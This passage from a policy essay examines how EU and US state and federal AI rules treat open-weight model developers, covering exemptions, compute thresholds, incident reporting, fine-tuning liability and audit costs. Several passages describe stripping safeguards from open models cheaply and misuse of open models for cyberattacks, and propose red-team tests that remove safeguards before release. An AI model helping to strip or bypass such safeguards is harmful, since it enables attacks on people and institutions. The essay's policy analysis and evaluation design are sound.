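A permanent duty to keep weights secure would ban open models, but current laws don't go that far. Illinois requires large developers to protect "unreleased" weights, according to Cooley. The earlier federal draft, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), covers only "nonpublic" weights. The EU's voluntary code also ends the duty once the developer publishes the weights. An open developer still needs good security until release, because a thief could otherwise get the model before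 anyone has finished testing it.

Continuous monitoring suits open-weight developers less well. An open developer can monitor its model on its own servers but not on those of a bank or a criminal who downloads it. California and Illinois mostly avoid the problem by asking large developers about risks from their own internal use, which an open developer can observe as well as a closed one. The EU also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess dangers that arise from use of the model anywhere in the EU, so an open developer would have to rely on researchers, news reports and complaints to learn about use outside its own servers.

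Incident reporting depends on what the developer knows. In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period begins when a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. An open-weight developer therefore doesn't break the law by failing to notice an incident on someone else's machine. But it will probably report fewer incidents than a closed developer with an equally dangerous model, and a regulator who only counted reports would conclude that the open model was safer.

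The definition of an incident could cause more trouble. Obernolte and Trahan's draft includes any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures", which a developer must report within 15 days or face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. It is unclear whether those measures have legally failed when a hobbyist strips the safeguards from an open model, though Congress could clarify this in one sentence. A cautious lawyer might advise a developer to report every version with its safeguards removed, or not to publish the weights at all.

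Updates by the original developer are easier to handle. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the EU always treats them as part of the same model, so the developer has to keep one file up to date. State laws require a new public report when a developer substantially modifies a frontier model. The federal draft gives releasing the weights as an example of such a modification if the release calls for a new risk assessment. In that case, a company that sold access to a model and later published the weights would have to report twice, which seems fair because the risk has changed.

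An order to withdraw a model has much less effect once the weights are public. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, it can also order a provider to take a model off the market. A closed developer could comply within an hour, but copies of an open model would stay in use even if its developer deleted the download page.

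### Europe's exemption and where it stops

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's open-source exemption means developers do not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on their models, or appoint a representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. Making money from the model in certain ways ends the exemption, such as charging businesses under a second licence or collecting personal data in return for access, unless the data is collected purely for security, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.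 Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* explains that a research-only licence doesn't qualify either. A university that bars commercial use out of caution could therefore face more paperwork than one that allows any use.

An open model loses the exemption entirely if it poses systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10^25 operations. At the computing price used earlier, a run of 9 × 10^24 operations costs about $12.6 million and one of 1.1 × 10^25 about $15.4 million. The larger run costs $2.8 million more and subjects an open developer to all three duties that the exemption had lifted, along with the EU's testing, reporting and security duties for systemic risk. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks. If it argues that its model is not capable enough to pose systemic risk, the duties still apply until the Commission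 agrees.

The Commission planned to review the compute threshold in 2026 while giving lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Raising the threshold to 10^26 would restore the exemption for open models that cost between $14 million and $140 million to train. The Commission would then have to find the dangerous ones and designate each one, which it already has the power to do.

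### One certified model, changed by someone else

Suppose a developer with $800 million in annual revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, obtains a safety certificate and publishes the weights. A company with 15 employees then fine-tunes the model to read insurance claims. A standard estimate of the computing this takes is

operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

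If the company trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of old claims, the training would take 6 × 10^19 operations and cost less than $100, far less than preparing the data.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the small company becomes the provider of a new model only if its changes use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Here, that threshold would be about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of about $93 million. The table shows who has duties in each variation of the case.

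| Company | What it does | EU duties | Duties under state frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Publishes the model | All duties for systemic risk | Public reports; yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 |
| 15-person company | Fine-tunes it to read claims | None as a model provider | None |
| The same company | Sells it for pricing health insurance | Must assess its own high-risk system, from December 2027 | None |
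| Well-funded company | Retrains it with 7 × 10^25 operations, for $98 million | All duties for systemic risk | Probably none |

The well-funded company probably escapes the state laws because California counts only the computing a developer itself used, and 7 × 10^25 is below the state's threshold. In the second row, nobody has to check whether the changed model is still safe, because the Illinois auditor examines only the original developer's compliance and the original certificate does not cover the new version.

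The original developer can make the small company's position much clearer by publishing how much computing it used to train the model. If the small company can't find or estimate that figure, a fixed threshold applies instead, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, which lowers it in this case from $93 million to about $4.7 million. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23 operations, or about $47,000, which a small company could easily spend.

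A company that modifies an ordinary model heavily enough to cross the threshold documents only its own changes. But if the model poses systemic risk, the company takes on every systemic-risk duty, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The amount of computing used to change a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models jointly with the House's China committee, says that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from a powerful open model. A $3,000 change uses about 1/30,000 of the computing needed to reach the European threshold in this example.

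According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indication of this. The Commission could therefore argue that someone who removed the safeguards had become a provider. But if it applied that reasoning broadly, every small company that fine-tuned a large model would have to wonder whether it had accidentally weakened a safeguard and taken on duties meant for a frontier developer.

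A small company can avoid some of the work by having a hosting firm run the open model. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) notes that such firms may offer contractual protections, support and established security controls. But this would also send business to the hosts with the most lawyers and engineers, much as websites kept using Google after the GDPR.

### Universities, start-ups and giants

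These rules usually don't apply to university groups. The EU's rules for general-purpose models normally exclude a model trained with less than 10^23 operations, an amount of compute that costs about $140,000, and the threshold in American frontier laws is a thousand times higher. A university group's main risk is choosing the wrong licence for a somewhat larger model.

Open-weight start-ups are more exposed in Europe than in the United States, where they would have to train a far larger model before any rules applied to them. In Europe, a model loses the exemption once its training takes $14 million of computing. Start-ups also have the most trouble meeting the exemption's conditions, because they need income and an obvious way to get it, charging large businesses for a licence, would break those conditions.

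Meta and Amazon can afford any audit described so far, but they can also stop publishing weights without much harm to their main businesses. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights, after years of publishing its Llama models. No American audit rule had taken effect by then, so audits can't have been the direct cause. Safety may have contributed, since Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes an assessment that the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing".

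Small developers could suffer from a rule that applies only to the largest ones. Many national AI projects start from an open model trained by a large company because they can't afford to train their own. If a strict rule led Meta or Amazon to keep its next model closed, these projects would lose their starting point.

### How much openness adds to safety and to danger

Open developers have a strong argument that their models are easier to scrutinise. Any researcher can download an open model, study its internals and publish the results without asking permission, whereas the assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI depend on those companies for access. The industry letter adds that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that customers who can run a model themselves avoid being locked in to one supplier. More than 230 organisations signed it, according to *Responsibility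 follows control*, an essay by the software developer Dries Buytaert on dri.es. The signatories include EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, but also Nvidia, Amazon and Google, which sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on.

Public weights can still replace only part of an audit, because they don't let outsiders read the company's internal records.

The letter relies on a comparison with open-source software that is weaker than it looks. People who run a program usually want to install the repair when someone finds a hole in it, but someone using a model to attack a bank doesn't want to install better safeguards. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* also distinguishes open weights from open-source software because users can easily remove a model's guardrails and nobody can recall the copies.

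Suppose a model has a hidden ability that causes an average of $10 million of damage a month. A closed developer notices and removes it after two months, so the damage is $20 million. Open copies remain useful to attackers for two years, until defenders have fixed the weaknesses that the attackers exploit, and the damage is $240 million. A test that catches half of such faults before release prevents an average of $10 million of damage per faulty closed model and $120 million per faulty open one. Spending more on testing before an open release therefore makes sense.

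The House Homeland Security Committee gives some evidence that the danger is real. An unnamed American frontier developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, about as well as Mythos Preview could. Mythos Preview is a closed American model that was considered too dangerous for general release five months before that report. The developer may compete with Zhipu, but the US government's standards agency also called Zhipu's model the most capable open one yet at cyberattacks. The committee also cites public reports that someone broke into several large banks in South Korea with an open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

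The same evidence weakens the case against less capable open models. If attackers can already download Zhipu's model, a weaker American one adds little to what they can do. The extra danger comes from the first open model to reach a new level of ability, so strictly checking that release would bring most of the safety benefit without burdening many later models.

### The same test, with different results

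Amodei has denied wanting to ban open weights. According to Buytaert's essay, he regards open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good, and supports compulsory safety testing of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Although this requirement would cover both kinds of model, its effects on their developers could be very unequal.

A rule might allow a model to complete no more than 5% of a set of cyberattack tasks. If a closed model and an open one each complete 40% without safeguards and 2% with them, the closed model would pass because its developer keeps the safeguards on, while the open one would fail because a competent tester would first remove them, as an attacker would. Closed developers could keep selling models with that level of ability, but open developers, which already trail by several months, could not publish them. This would protect the leading closed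 developers far more than an audit fee would.

The unequal result may be justified, since the open model is easier to misuse, but the test should be equally hard on closed models' safeguards. If the tester is given $5,000 and a week to strip an open model's defences, it should have the same budget and time to bypass a closed model's safeguards and obtain help with an attack. The case for releasing a closed model that failed under those conditions would be no stronger than for an open model that failed. Open developers would have good reason to insist on this rule in any industry standards body that lets them vote.

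### Would users go to China or to closed models?

The House Homeland Security Committee requested documents from companies including Airbnb and DoorDash. It found that companies use Chinese open models because they are cheap, adaptable and close to the frontier, and that no American open model matches them at the price. Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Qwen, according to the Reuters report *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). A company that lost its American open model would probably try a Chinese one before paying for a closed one.

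Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*, reported that the industry letter used this to argue against early restrictions. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* goes further and calls policies that impede domestic open developers the greatest potential threat to American leadership in AI. That seems exaggerated for the rules in force, which cost Amazon almost nothing. The worry is more reasonable for a test that American open models would fail and foreign ones would never take.

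How much a rule entrenches the leading closed developers also depends on how the government treats Chinese models. Suppose a rule ends development of an open American model that 100 companies use. If 60 switch to a Chinese model, 30 switch to a closed one and 10 keep the old version, closed developers gain 30 customers. If the government then bans Chinese models and those 60 also move to closed developers, the gain is 90.

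*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the United States had no such ban in October 2026, only narrower measures such as limits on government purchases and support for domestic open models. The Trump administration was also considering making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. A ban could not delete copies that companies already have, so it would mainly affect those that openly comply. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that export controls work only at certain points before the weights are public.

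Chinese models may not remain a cheap alternative. The House committee says that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, a country that had driven out its own open developers would have only closed models for its most demanding work.

### Making room for open developers

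A check before release, with few duties afterwards, suits open models best because the developer can't withdraw the weights once they are public. The tester should remove the safeguards and fine-tune the model for dangerous tasks, as an attacker would. This check can still miss dangers, because people keep finding new ways to get more out of an old model. A developer should therefore have to report dangers it learns about after release, even if it can only warn people.

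In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan argues for agreed standards on when openness is justified, and mentions restricted access to medical databases as a possible analogy. A staged release could restrict access temporarily. The developer would offer the model through its own servers for two months, let researchers attack it, and publish the weights if they found nothing serious. The delay would cost a well-funded company little, but a start-up might need help paying for the servers.

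Public money could cover the test itself. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, the government's testing centre, from 2027 to 2029. If Congress passed it and a tenth of the money went to open models, that share would pay for about 16 to 33 light audits a year at the price Brundage and colleagues estimate. The subsidy should go only to developers with little revenue, because some companies that publish weights, such as Amazon, don't need it.

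Shared documentation would help the companies that build on open models. Europe exempts the original developer from writing documentation for them, but a company that wants to use the model in a medical device still needs the information. If 500 companies each spend $4,000 working out the same facts about one model, they spend $2 million in total. The developer could write those facts down once for a small fraction of that, and a public grant could pay for the work without ending the exemption.

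The developer could publish its safety tests along with the documentation. A small company that had fine-tuned the model could then rerun the tests and show customers any change in the scores. This would cost much less than a new audit and would catch the most common problem, a safeguard that fine-tuning has weakened by accident, but it would not stop someone from removing the safeguards on purpose.
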